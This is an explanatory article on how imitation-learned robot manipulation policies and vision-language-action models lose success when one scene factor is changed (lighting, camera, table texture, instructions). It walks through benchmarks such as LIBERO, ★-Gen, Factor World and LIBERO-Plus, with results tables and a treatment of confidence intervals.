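# Which scene changes break robot manipulation policies: studies that vary one factor at a time

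## How robots learn manipulation from demonstrations

Robot manipulation means using a robot's arm and hand to grasp, move, assemble or otherwise alter objects. Objects, positions and contacts combine in so many ways that nobody can write a rule for each case. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* that most current systems therefore learn a *policy* from data. A policy is a function that takes the robot's observations and a goal and returns the next action. A *visuomotor policy* works directly from camera images, often with the robot's joint readings added, and outputs motions.

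Robots usually learn manipulation from demonstrations, an approach called *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the images and commands, and the policy is then trained to reproduce those commands. The main alternative is to let the robot try things and reward it for what works. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives two reasons to prefer demonstrations: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot does less risky exploring.

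A policy trained on demonstrations can complete a task almost every time in the scene where people recorded them, yet fail at the same task when someone dims the lights, moves the camera or lays a patterned cloth on the table. To find out which changes cause failures, researchers alter one property of the scene at a time, called a *factor of variation*, and count how many attempts succeed.

### One pick-up task from recording to execution

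Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, with instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". For each task, human experts steered the simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving things in three dimensions, and recorded 50 successful runs. Each run is a sequence of alternating observations and actions. An action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a command to open or close it.

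The observation consists of camera images and joint readings. A *third-person camera* watches the scene from outside and shows the bottle, the basket and the arm together, though the arm may block its view of the bottle during the grasp. A *wrist camera* on the robot's hand shows the bottle close up and in relation to the fingers, but the basket may stay out of frame until the hand has nearly reached it. Many set-ups use both cameras. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), which tests policies on following a surgeon's suture, uses robots with one camera on the arm and one at the side. *Joint readings* are the angles of the arm's joints and the opening of the gripper. They determine where the hand is but give no information about the bottle.

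Training then adjusts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, until its outputs match the recorded commands as closely as possible. In the simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, the objective for one task is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o^i_t,\ell),\,a^i_t\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $o^i_t$ is the observation at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a^i_t$ is the command the person gave at that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the policy's output departs from the person's command. Liu and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the policy assigns a low probability to the person's command. Other researchers use the absolute difference between the two actions.

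This is ordinary regression. The sum covers only moments in the demonstrations and has no term for the bottle, the basket or whether the attempt succeeds. A policy gets a perfect score if it produces the demonstrated motion at each of those moments, whatever part of the image it uses.

At test time, the policy controls the robot without a human operator. It receives the current images, joint readings and instruction, and outputs a motion. The robot carries out the motion, and the policy then receives new images and repeats the process. Most recent policies output several actions at once, called a *chunk*, and process new images only after the robot has executed them. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small policy that executes twelve actions on LIBERO before processing new images.

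The loop lets the robot correct itself. In eight trials with a real two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues moved the cup or the plate by hand while the robot was working. The robot re-aimed within the next chunk and finished the task all eight times.

The simulator ends the attempt when the task's logical test is met (here, that the salad dressing is in the basket) or when time runs out. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass the test.

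### Small policies and pretrained ones

Two kinds of policy recur in the studies. The older kind is a fairly small network trained from scratch on demonstrations of the task alone. The standard examples are ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which introduced action chunks, and Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. The surgery study trained both on its own recordings, in versions with about 52 million and 263 million parameters.

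A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers fine-tune that network to output robot actions, usually on a large pool of robot data, and then fine-tune it again on demonstrations of the target task. Kadam and Parsa's (2026) survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 970,000 robot episodes, while π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. π0's successor, π0.5, came out in 2025 and remains a common base for fine-tuning, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

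Researchers hope that a model trained on web data showing many bottles and tables will also work with new ones. But the last stage of training is still imitation of recorded actions, so everything above about the objective applies to it.

Chen and colleagues collected published LIBERO results for both kinds of policy and compared them with their own. Their small policy, CoRP, has no language model trained on web images, but it starts from a pretrained image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features.

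| Policy | Parameters | Pretrained starting point | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 84 million | No large pretrained model | 67.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 157 million | No large pretrained model | 72.4% |
| CoRP | 49 million | Image encoder | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 7.0 billion | Vision-language model | 76.5% |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | Vision-language model | 94.1% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | Vision-language model | 96.9% |

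The rows come from different papers with different training recipes, so small differences mean little. CoRP matches π0.5 with under a sixtieth of the parameters, so size does not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. When Chen and colleagues started CoRP's image encoder from random weights instead of pretrained ones, success fell from 97.0% to 78.1%. They did not test whether such a small policy copes with scenes unlike its training scenes, which VLAs are supposed to do well.

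### Leaving the demonstrated path

Suppose the gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of the salad dressing. The experts who recorded the demonstrations rarely made that mistake, so the policy has few examples of how to recover. It has to extrapolate, so its next motion is a little worse, and the next image is even less like the ones it was trained on. This drift away from the training data is called *covariate shift*, and the growth of the error is called *compounding error*.

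Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study physical systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly by itself in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Even for these systems, they construct problems where a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors during execution exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

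This theorem describes the worst case, and real tasks may accumulate less error. In the same paper's simulations, diffusion policies accumulated less error than plain behaviour cloning, and executing actions in chunks reduced it further. According to the paper, error also stays limited when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path, because the recordings then include positions such as a centimetre to the left of it.

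Covariate shift is a kind of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is later used. The robot can cause this difference through its own mistakes, or someone can cause it by changing the scene before the robot moves.

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations recorded on three tables. The robot had to pick up an object named in the instruction, such as a Pepsi can. In familiar conditions it succeeded 91.7% of the time. When the researchers covered the surface under the objects with patterned paper, success fell to 52.8%, even though the can was as easy to see and grasp as before.

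Closed-loop control helps less when the tabletop changes than when someone moves the cup. After the cup moves, the next image shows its new position, so the policy can correct its motion, but a changed tabletop remains just as unfamiliar in every later image.

### The LIBERO suites

Many later experiments modify LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks that Liu and colleagues designed to study how a robot learns one task after another. Most researchers now use four suites of ten tasks from it as a general test. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and has to choose between two identical bowls by their location. In LIBERO-Object, each task involves a different object, such as the salad dressing. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same and only the goal changes. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks that combine these demands.

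Researchers usually train a policy on the 50 demonstrations per task and then test it 50 times on each task. The test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose *LIBERO-PRO* is one of the modified versions, point out that the instruction, objects, background and goal are the same. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye (in the sample scene file that Liu and colleagues print, a bowl starts somewhere in a square about five centimetres wide). Leading models now score 97% or 98%, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

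### Several rules that fit the same demonstrations

A policy that puts the salad dressing in the basket nearly every time may have learned any of several rules. The intended rule is to find the object the instruction names and grasp it. But the bottle stands in almost the same place in all 50 demonstrations, so a policy could also reach for whatever object stands there. Or it could ignore the objects and the instruction, recognise the general look of the scene and repeat the motion that went with it. These rules produce practically the same actions on the demonstrations, so behaviour cloning gives them practically the same loss. They also produce the same actions in the standard test scenes, so one would expect a score of 98% from any of them.

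The bottle's place is an example of a *cue*, a feature that went along with the correct action in training but does not define the task. Whether a policy can pass a test by relying on a cue depends on the scenes. Chen and colleagues retrained CoRP without the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten different goals, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks. On LIBERO-Object, the policy succeeded in 100.0% of attempts without instructions and 99.4% with them. The scene alone is enough to identify the task there, so a perfect score on that suite is not evidence that a policy uses language.

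Finding out which rule a policy follows requires a *separating test*, a scene in which the cue and the task require different actions. Zhou and colleagues ran several such tests with the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the VLA grasped the soup, which rules out the intended rule but fits both of the others. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing, which a policy that looked for some object to grasp would not do. The arm also made nearly the same motion when the instruction was a string of random letters.

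Zhou and colleagues conclude that such models are recalling memorised motions. That is the most natural reading of the runs they show, but these are individual examples and do not establish how often each failure happens or whether every VLA shares it.

The problem can also occur when objects move. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general condition. It divides everything that varies in the recordings into properties that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the position of the target object, and properties that do not, such as the viewpoint and the background. A policy can lower its loss by relying on the second group only if the two groups vary together in the training data, because otherwise the second group does not help predict the action.

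They then created the condition on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0 on two batches of demonstrations, each with its own instruction and camera viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. Choosing the task by viewpoint would have been correct every time in the training data.

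## What counts as one factor of variation

A new kitchen counter looks different from the old one and is often a different height. When a policy that worked at the old counter fails at the new one, either difference could be the reason. If appearance caused the failure, the correct motion was the same but the policy responded wrongly to the new image. If height caused it, the arm had to stop at a level that may not have appeared in any demonstration. Xie and colleagues used this example to criticise earlier robustness checks, one of which had found that new countertops hurt a policy more than new *distractors* (objects in the scene that the robot does not have to handle). That finding is useful to anyone who plans to move a robot to another kitchen, but it doesn't show what to fix.

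### From robustness checks to controlled changes

In 2021, Xing, Gupta and colleagues made an early attempt at a repeatable protocol in *KitchenShift*. They trained policies on demonstrations of a multi-stage task in a simulated kitchen, then changed the kitchen and tested the policies without further training. The policies performed poorly under new lighting, new camera views and new object orientations.

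Xie and colleagues count seven factors in KitchenShift, with fewer than ten settings for each. Some, such as lighting, don't change the correct motion, while others, such as the direction a kettle's handle faces, may require a different grasp. *D5RL* (2024) reused the same kitchen but randomised object positions, textures, lighting and the type of kettle together at the start of each episode, so nobody can trace a failure there to one property.

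Xie and colleagues treated the countertop's appearance and height as separate factors. In their real-robot tests, they covered the work surface with patterned paper, which changed its appearance but not its height. They put the same paper on the wall behind the workspace, so they could compare a new table surface with a new background while keeping the pattern the same. Height was impractical to vary on the real robot, so they studied it only in Factor World, their simulator with 11 factors.

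Simulators allow even tighter control. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), each test run has one perturbation at one strength and keeps the task, random seed, goal and success check of a matching run. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar pairs and also fixes the policy's own randomness. Many policies start from random noise when they generate an action, and Wang and colleagues found that the same policy produced different actions in the same scene unless they fixed that noise. Without this step, some of the difference between two runs would be due to chance.

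Even perfect pairing does not make the sizes of changes in different factors comparable. The mildest lighting change in RoboCasa-Shift dims the light to 80% of its normal intensity, and the mildest camera change turns the camera by up to two degrees. Wang and colleagues warn that these two levels are not physically equivalent.

### A definition built on the correct motion

A factor of variation is a property of the scene or set-up that an experimenter can change while the success test and every other property on the study's list stay the same. To interpret a failure, one also has to know whether the change alters the correct motion.

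The most developed answer is ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"), which Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They write a task as

$$\tau = \big(p_\tau(s_0),\ l_\tau,\ R_\tau\big)$$

where $p_\tau(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting states, $l_\tau$ is the instruction and $R_\tau$ is the rule that decides whether a run succeeded. A fixed function turns each state into a camera image, so the starting states also determine the distribution of first images, $p_\tau(o_0)$. A perturbation turns the task $\tau$ into a new task $\tau_P$. It is

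- *visual* if the first images change: $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau_P}(o_0)$;
- *semantic* if the instruction changes: $l_\tau \neq l_{\tau_P}$;
- *behavioural* if an expert policy that succeeds at the task would have to choose its actions differently.

A perturbation can meet several of these conditions at once. A purely visual one meets only the first, because it changes the images but not how the expert would move the arm.

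The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) makes a similar distinction, separating changes in how a state appears to the learner from changes in the starting state, the physics or the reward. This is not the same as separating changes that leave the correct motion the same from those that alter it. For example, painting a plate orange changes the physical state of the world but not the correct motion.

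For policies trained on demonstrations, it is better to group scene changes by whether they require the robot to move differently. A policy that only replayed a recorded motion would pass every purely visual test, but it would fail if someone moved the object far enough. Robustness to changes in lighting or tablecloths is therefore weak evidence that a policy has located the object at all.

Three yes-or-no conditions give seven possible combinations, which Gao and colleagues call categories. They divide these into 22 narrower *axes*.

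| Category | Axes | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The sink is a different colour |
| Semantic | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Put carrot in sink", in the same scene |
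| Visual and semantic | 1 | From "pick up the purple cup" to a blue cup and "pick up the blue cup" |
| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot, in the scene and in the instruction |

Factors are one level below axes. For example, a dimmer lamp is a perturbation, lighting is the factor, and lighting belongs with image blur on an axis for changes that simple image editing can imitate. Gao and colleagues consider the seven categories exhaustive for policies that take images and text as input, but they acknowledge that the factors and axes are subjective groupings.

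They also consider only *atomic* perturbations, which they "loosely define as involving a single change". Going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup" is not atomic, because both the object and the action change. The blue cup is atomic even though the image and the instruction both change, because the wording changes only to match the colour. The zucchini also counts, although it differs from a carrot in colour, shape and weight. "Single" means one change in a person's description of the scene, so a more detailed description would give a different count.

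Other benchmarks count factors differently. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) divides factors into attributes. For example, the camera is a factor, and its orientation, distance and position are attributes. A test in this benchmark is single-factor if it involves only one factor, so turning the camera and moving it back in the same test would apparently still qualify. LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks, groups changes more loosely. According to *DIVA* (2026), its "object layout" factor includes both scenes with added objects and scenes with a displaced target. A single success rate for this factor averages two different cases, because a policy should act as before when an object is added but reach somewhere else when the target is displaced.

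The three-way division has nevertheless spread. *RoboPlayground* (2026) sorts its tests by it, and *Colosseum V2* (Morgan and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual change in nearly the same way. Its 2024 predecessor, *THE COLOSSEUM*, used some narrower factors that do not exist in every task, such as the object that receives another object.

### Five hard cases

Xie and colleagues shone bright LED lamps through coloured filters, which changed the apparent colour of the surfaces and cast new shadows but left the objects, their paint, their positions and the correct motion unchanged. ★-Gen treats lighting and object colour as separate factors, yet a red lamp and a coat of red paint can redden the same pixels. The factor therefore has to be defined by what the experimenter changes, here the lamp, because the image alone cannot show which one changed. Coloured light can also affect how well an instruction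 fits the scene. The objects included a blue chip bag and a green jalapeño chip bag, and if an instruction picks out a bag by colour, coloured light can make the same words fit less well.

Making an object larger can leave the instruction, colour and position fixed, but it changes how far the gripper must open, and usually the object's weight and the margin for error. A larger margin can make the object easier to grasp. If success rises with a bigger can, the policy may have coped well with an unfamiliar object, or the can may be easier for any policy. Telling these explanations apart takes an extra comparison, such as with a policy trained on the bigger can.

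A change in an object's size or shape may or may not change the correct motion. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) notes that the old strategy still works if a new shape allows much the same grasp, and that otherwise the policy has to handle the object differently. Gao and colleagues class every change of size or shape as both visual and behavioural, which is too coarse for a can two millimetres wider, since the same motion may still work. Xie and colleagues built size and shape into Factor World but left them out of their experiments, because a scripted expert that can handle any object is harder to write.

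A higher table can have the same surface, objects and arrangement, but their height relative to the robot changes, and so does the correct motion. The image also changes unless the camera rises with the table. Gao and colleagues lowered a sink relative to the robot by raising the table under the robot. They also raised a knife on a block, which they classify as moving an object because the plate stayed where it was. The new kitchen counter therefore changes at least two factors, its pattern (visual) and its height (visual and behavioural).

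**Moving only the camera** changes nearly every pixel but not the arm's correct path. Gao and colleagues call this change purely visual, which is right if the policy outputs motions in the robot's own coordinates. If it outputs them relative to the camera, the correct numbers change too. The formal definition in ★-Gen also needs a small correction. It makes the function that turns states into images part of the environment, not the task, so a perturbation of the task can move the camera only if the state includes the camera's position. With two cameras, the experimenter must also say which one moved. Wang and colleagues, for example, turn the third-person camera and leave the wrist view alone.

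**Moving the target object** leaves the instruction and the object's appearance fixed and changes only a small part of the image, but the arm has to go somewhere else. The hard part is deciding whether the demonstrations already cover that motion. If they include bottles ten centimetres to the left, placing a bottle there doesn't test generalization.

*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) defines generalization by comparing each test with the training demonstrations. A test is in-distribution if some demonstration matches it in both look and motion. It requires visual generalization if some demonstrations have the right motion but all of those look different, and behavioural generalization if no demonstration has the right motion.

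AI models that read images and text applied these definitions to 35 of the taxonomy's real-robot tests. Their labels matched the human labels on 60% to 77% of the tests, depending on the model, and most disagreements involved visually subtle changes. The method relies on the first image and the instruction, so it can miss a difference that appears only during contact, such as how tightly a part fits into a slot.

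### The taxonomy on real robots

For their main experiment, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations. The four base tasks were: put the carrot on the plate, put the knife on the plate, flip the pot upright, and put the plate in the sink. The carrot and knife tasks start from one scene and the pot and plate tasks from another, so a policy cannot infer the task from the scene alone, which it can do on LIBERO-Object.

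The study tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a third-party reimplementation of π0. Each was trained on Bridge V2, then on a mix of Bridge V2 and new demonstrations of the base tasks, with 10 each for the carrot and knife and 50 each for the pot and plate. The 55 perturbations covered 13 of the 22 axes. Each model attempted every perturbation and the four unchanged tasks five times, for a total of 885 trials.

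To keep everything else fixed, the researchers periodically compared the live camera image with the demonstration images and readjusted the scene. They changed the sink's colour in software, recolouring its pixels in each frame before the policy received the image, so nothing physical changed.

Adding up their counts for the three models gives the following totals.

| What changed | Correct motion | Successes | Rate |
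|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Distractors or sink colour | Same | 69 of 120 | 58% |
| Plate colour | Same | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Camera position | Same | 8 of 60 | 13% |
| Instruction uses other verbs | Same | 28 of 60 | 47% |
| Instruction names the object by colour | Same | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Instruction names the object by location | Same | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| Instruction needs general knowledge or has a typo | Same | 9 of 60 | 15% |
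| Object position or orientation | Different | 63 of 120 | 53% |
| Table height | Different | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Object size or shape | Different | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Goal location, in the instruction | Different | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Action, in the instruction | Different | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Object, in the scene and the instruction | Different | 11 of 60 | 18% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that all three models often failed when only the wording of the instruction changed, even though each contains a pretrained language model.

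They also conclude that, except for camera changes, purely visual changes are generally easier than behavioural ones, and they advise researchers to concentrate on behaviour. The totals only partly support this. Lowering the sink required a different motion but reduced success no more than adding distractors or recolouring the sink. Among behavioural changes, the large losses come from new sizes, shapes, objects and actions. Whether a change alters the correct motion is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reduce success.

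Each condition had only five attempts, and some of the results are strange. With the camera moved, π0 put the knife on the plate in all five attempts but never the carrot, even though both tasks started from the same scene. It may have reached for the knife under either instruction, which would produce these results, but success counts alone cannot confirm that.

Some tests also changed more than their labels suggest. In one "size or shape" test, a red bowl replaced a pink plate while the instruction still said "plate". The listed instruction for one typo test is "put plait on plate", though the base task was to put the plate in the sink. The robot failed all 15 attempts, but if it received those words, the failures have little to do with spelling.

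Other comparisons varied the model. Pretraining OpenVLA on a larger and more varied pool of robot data raised its average success on visual and behavioural axes from 22% to 48%, but did not significantly improve success on camera position or on object size and shape. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with a 7-billion-parameter one raised success on reworded instructions from 18% to 35%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Several of the significant results have p-values just under 0.05, and with this many comparisons, one or two could be due to chance.

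A second study used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, on longer tasks such as folding a dress. It covered 17 base tasks and 68 perturbations in 390 trials, and scored partial progress instead of success. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary VLA from Google DeepMind, consistently beat a diffusion policy and a version of π0. It handled instructions translated into another language, while the other two failed almost entirely, so VLAs are apparently not inherently weak on changed instructions.

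*REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark that uses the ★-Gen axes, partly confirmed these results for two versions of π0. Both found changed instructions surprisingly hard, especially those that required knowledge of the world, and both struggled to adapt their motions to unseen objects. But new actions on a familiar object, the worst row in the table above, caused relatively small losses in REALM.

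## Measuring the effect of one factor

Gao and colleagues ran five attempts per condition, so they could detect large failures but could not reliably rank the factors. Two other studies tried to rank them. Xie and colleagues (2023) changed one factor at a time, both on a real robot and in simulation. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on thousands of altered LIBERO scenes.

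Both studies rely on the same quantity. The *generalization gap* for a factor $F$ is

$$G_F = P_T - P_F$$

The gap for factor $F$ is $P_T - P_F$, where $P_T$ is the success rate in the training conditions and $P_F$ is the success rate after the experimenter gives factor $F$ new values and changes nothing else in the scene. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time under the training lamp and 60% under new lamps has a lighting gap of 30 percentage points.

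The subtraction removes failures unrelated to the change. If a robot drops one can in ten under any lamp, those drops don't count toward the effect of changing the lamps. However, an error in the baseline $P_T$ shifts every gap by the same amount.

### Six objects on a real robot

Xie and colleagues tested RT-1, a policy that Google researchers published in 2022. It receives the last six images from the robot's head camera and an instruction such as "pick pepsi can". It outputs ten numbers, each with 256 possible values. Seven control the arm and gripper, and three control the wheeled base. The 115,000 training demonstrations covered 13 skills, with the most data for picking up objects. The robot's head pointed the same way in every demonstration, but its base started from a different place each time.

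The researchers chose six objects and prepared two new lighting conditions, three new sets of distractors, three patterned papers for the table, three for the wall behind it, and two new head angles to change the camera view. The robot tried each object twice per setting, and the researchers shuffled the objects' positions between attempts. Each policy therefore made 12 attempts per setting, or 24 each for lighting and camera and 36 for each of the other factors. The study tested six differently trained policies with 240 attempts each, 1,440 in total. The unchanged scene probably had only 12 attempts per policy, because the single factors and two combinations of factors account for the other 228.

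The published percentages are for the policy that Xie and colleagues trained with randomly cropped and recoloured images, and each matches a whole number of successes under this protocol. The last column shows how far each rate could be off through chance alone.

| What changed | Successes | Success rate | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | – | 65–99% |
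| Background | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 3 | 75–96% |
| Lighting | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 8 | 64–93% |
| Distractors | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 11 | 65–90% |
| Table texture | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 39 | 37–68% |
| Camera angle | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 46 | 28–65% |

Performance fell 3 points with patterned paper on the wall and 39 points with the same paper on the table. Xie and colleagues link the camera result to the fixed head angle in the demonstrations. They suggest that the policies handled new backgrounds easily because the demonstrations already included many backgrounds. If so, part of the ranking reflects the training data and would change with different demonstrations.

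### What 24 attempts can show

If the robot's true success rate with its head turned were 60%, we would expect about 14 successes in 24 attempts, but 11 or fewer would still happen by chance about one time in nine. The observed 11 successes out of 24 (45.8%) are therefore compatible with a true rate well above or well below that figure.

A 95% confidence interval puts numbers on this. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated experiments, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small counts, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

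$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For the camera, $\hat p = 0.458$ and $n = 24$, so the interval is $(0.538 \pm 0.215)/1.160$, or 28% to 65%. The same calculation gives 37% to 68% for table texture and 75% to 96% for background.

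The camera and table-texture intervals overlap almost entirely, so the experiment does not show that turning the camera is worse than changing the tabletop. Distinguishing true success rates of 46% and 53% with 80% probability would take roughly 800 attempts per condition. Both intervals lie entirely below the one for background, which is strong evidence that camera and tabletop changes are harder for the policy than background changes. The intervals for background, lighting and distractors also overlap. The data therefore support two groups, with the camera and tabletop in the harder one, but not an order within either group.

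Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. For example, the interval for the unchanged scene starts at 65%, about where the interval for the camera change ends. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. If turning the head made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 of 12 against 11 of 24 would occur about 1% of the time. For table texture, the probability is about 2%.

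The three small gaps are much less certain. One more failure in the unchanged scene would have lowered the baseline to 10 of 12, or 83.3%, making the lighting gap zero and the background gap negative.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow as estimates of performance on new tabletops in general, which is what most people want to know. The 36 attempts on new tabletops used only three tabletop papers, so if one was unusually confusing to the policy, the average would largely reflect that paper. With 60 attempts, testing thirty papers twice each would be more informative than testing two papers thirty times each.

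More attempts narrow the interval slowly, because halving its width takes about four times as many. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) gives a margin of at most 7 points either way for 200 simulated attempts. The margin is close to 20 points at 24 attempts and about 2.5 at 1,600. Few groups can run 1,600 attempts per factor on a physical robot, which is the main reason for doing this work in simulation.

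### The ranking in Factor World

Xie and colleagues built Factor World on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks that all take place at the same table in front of the same background. They used three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and pulling a door open. They trained a small network by behaviour cloning on demonstrations from scripted experts with access to the exact positions of the objects.

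The researchers compared seven of the simulator's factors: lighting, distractors, background, table texture, object texture, camera position and table position. For each factor, they drew 100 new values and measured the gap, averaging over the three tasks and five training runs per task. They tested the policies on textures and distractors that were not used in training.

As on the real robot, backgrounds, distractors and lighting were easier in simulation than table textures and camera positions. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and moving the table was about as hard as giving it a new texture. Backgrounds were harder than distractors and lighting in simulation, although they had been the easiest factor on the real robot. That fits the explanation about the recordings, since the simulated training sets did not favour backgrounds. The gaps for every factor also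 shrank, from as much as 40 points to under 10, when the demonstrations came from 100 different environments instead of five.

The measured effect of camera or table position depends on how far the experimenters choose to move it, whereas a texture is either new or not. The ranking above used the narrowest range, 2.5 centimetres either way along each axis, for a table measuring 70 by 40 centimetres. When Xie and colleagues widened the range to 7.5 centimetres for both training and testing, the gap roughly doubled for both factors. Table position had tied with table texture on the narrow range but would have ranked as clearly harder on the wide one, although the textures had not changed.

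### The design of LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues started from the 40 tasks in the four standard LIBERO suites and generated 500 altered versions per suite for each of seven factors, 14,000 in all. They removed versions that most or all of a set of published models could already solve, then balanced the rest across the different kinds of change, leaving 10,030. A policy attempts each version once, normally without any training on altered scenes.

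| Factor | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, distance or direction of the third-person camera | 1,599 |
| Robot starting pose | Joint positions of the arm at the start | 1,550 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction, rewritten by a language model | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Texture of the room or of the work surface | 1,076 |
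| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or glass-like distortion in the images | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target object | 1,525 |

Several of these factors are broader than those Xie and colleagues used. The background factor combines room textures with tabletop textures, which the real-robot study found to be very different. The layout factor combines distractors with displaced targets.

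Half of the ten models are OpenVLA or derived from it. Three are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA that outputs whole chunks of continuous actions, and another, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT with some reinforcement learning added. The table shows five of the ten models, chosen for contrast. π0-FAST is related to π0 and turns its actions into compressed text-like tokens. UniVLA first predicts abstract actions, which a small decoder translates into motions.

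| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 13.8 | 65.1 | 1.8 |
| Robot starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 46.2 |
| Language | 23.0 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 69.6 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 21.2 |
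| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 31.9 |
| All variants | 15.6 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 61.6 | 42.9 |

Each of the ten models did worst on either the camera or the robot's starting pose, and for six of them these were the two worst factors. For three others (NORA, WorldVLA and UniVLA), sensor noise was the second-worst factor. π0-FAST did slightly better with a moved camera than with reworded instructions, but it succeeded in only 21.6% of attempts when the arm started in a different pose. Averaged over all ten models and the original 14,000 variants, the gap was 62 points for the camera, 60 for the starting pose, 40 for noise, 30 each for layout and light, 25 for language and 23 for background.

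The small gap for language is misleading. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, like CoRP, hardly needed an instruction on LIBERO-Object, so rewording the instruction could do little harm there. A small gap can mean that a policy handles a change well or that it was never using what changed.

Chance is a minor problem with more than 1,000 attempts per factor, because the 95% interval extends at most 3 points either way. *DIVA*, which tests a modified OpenVLA-OFT on the same variants, reports a standard deviation of 0.43 points in its overall score across five random seeds. However, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboSeed* that a single attempt per variant does not show whether a policy would succeed on that variant again. In their own run, 101 variants had more than one recorded result, and the results conflicted for three of them.

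The choice of variants matters more. After the filtering, all ten models scored lower on camera and starting pose, as expected when easy cases are removed. All ten scored higher on light and background, presumably because the rebalancing also dropped some of the harder kinds of variant. For OpenVLA-OFT, light rose from 85.8% to 88.7% while starting pose fell from 37.2% to 31.9%. The hardest and easiest factors kept their order, but the gap between their scores grew for reasons unrelated to the policies.

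### Scores in late 2026

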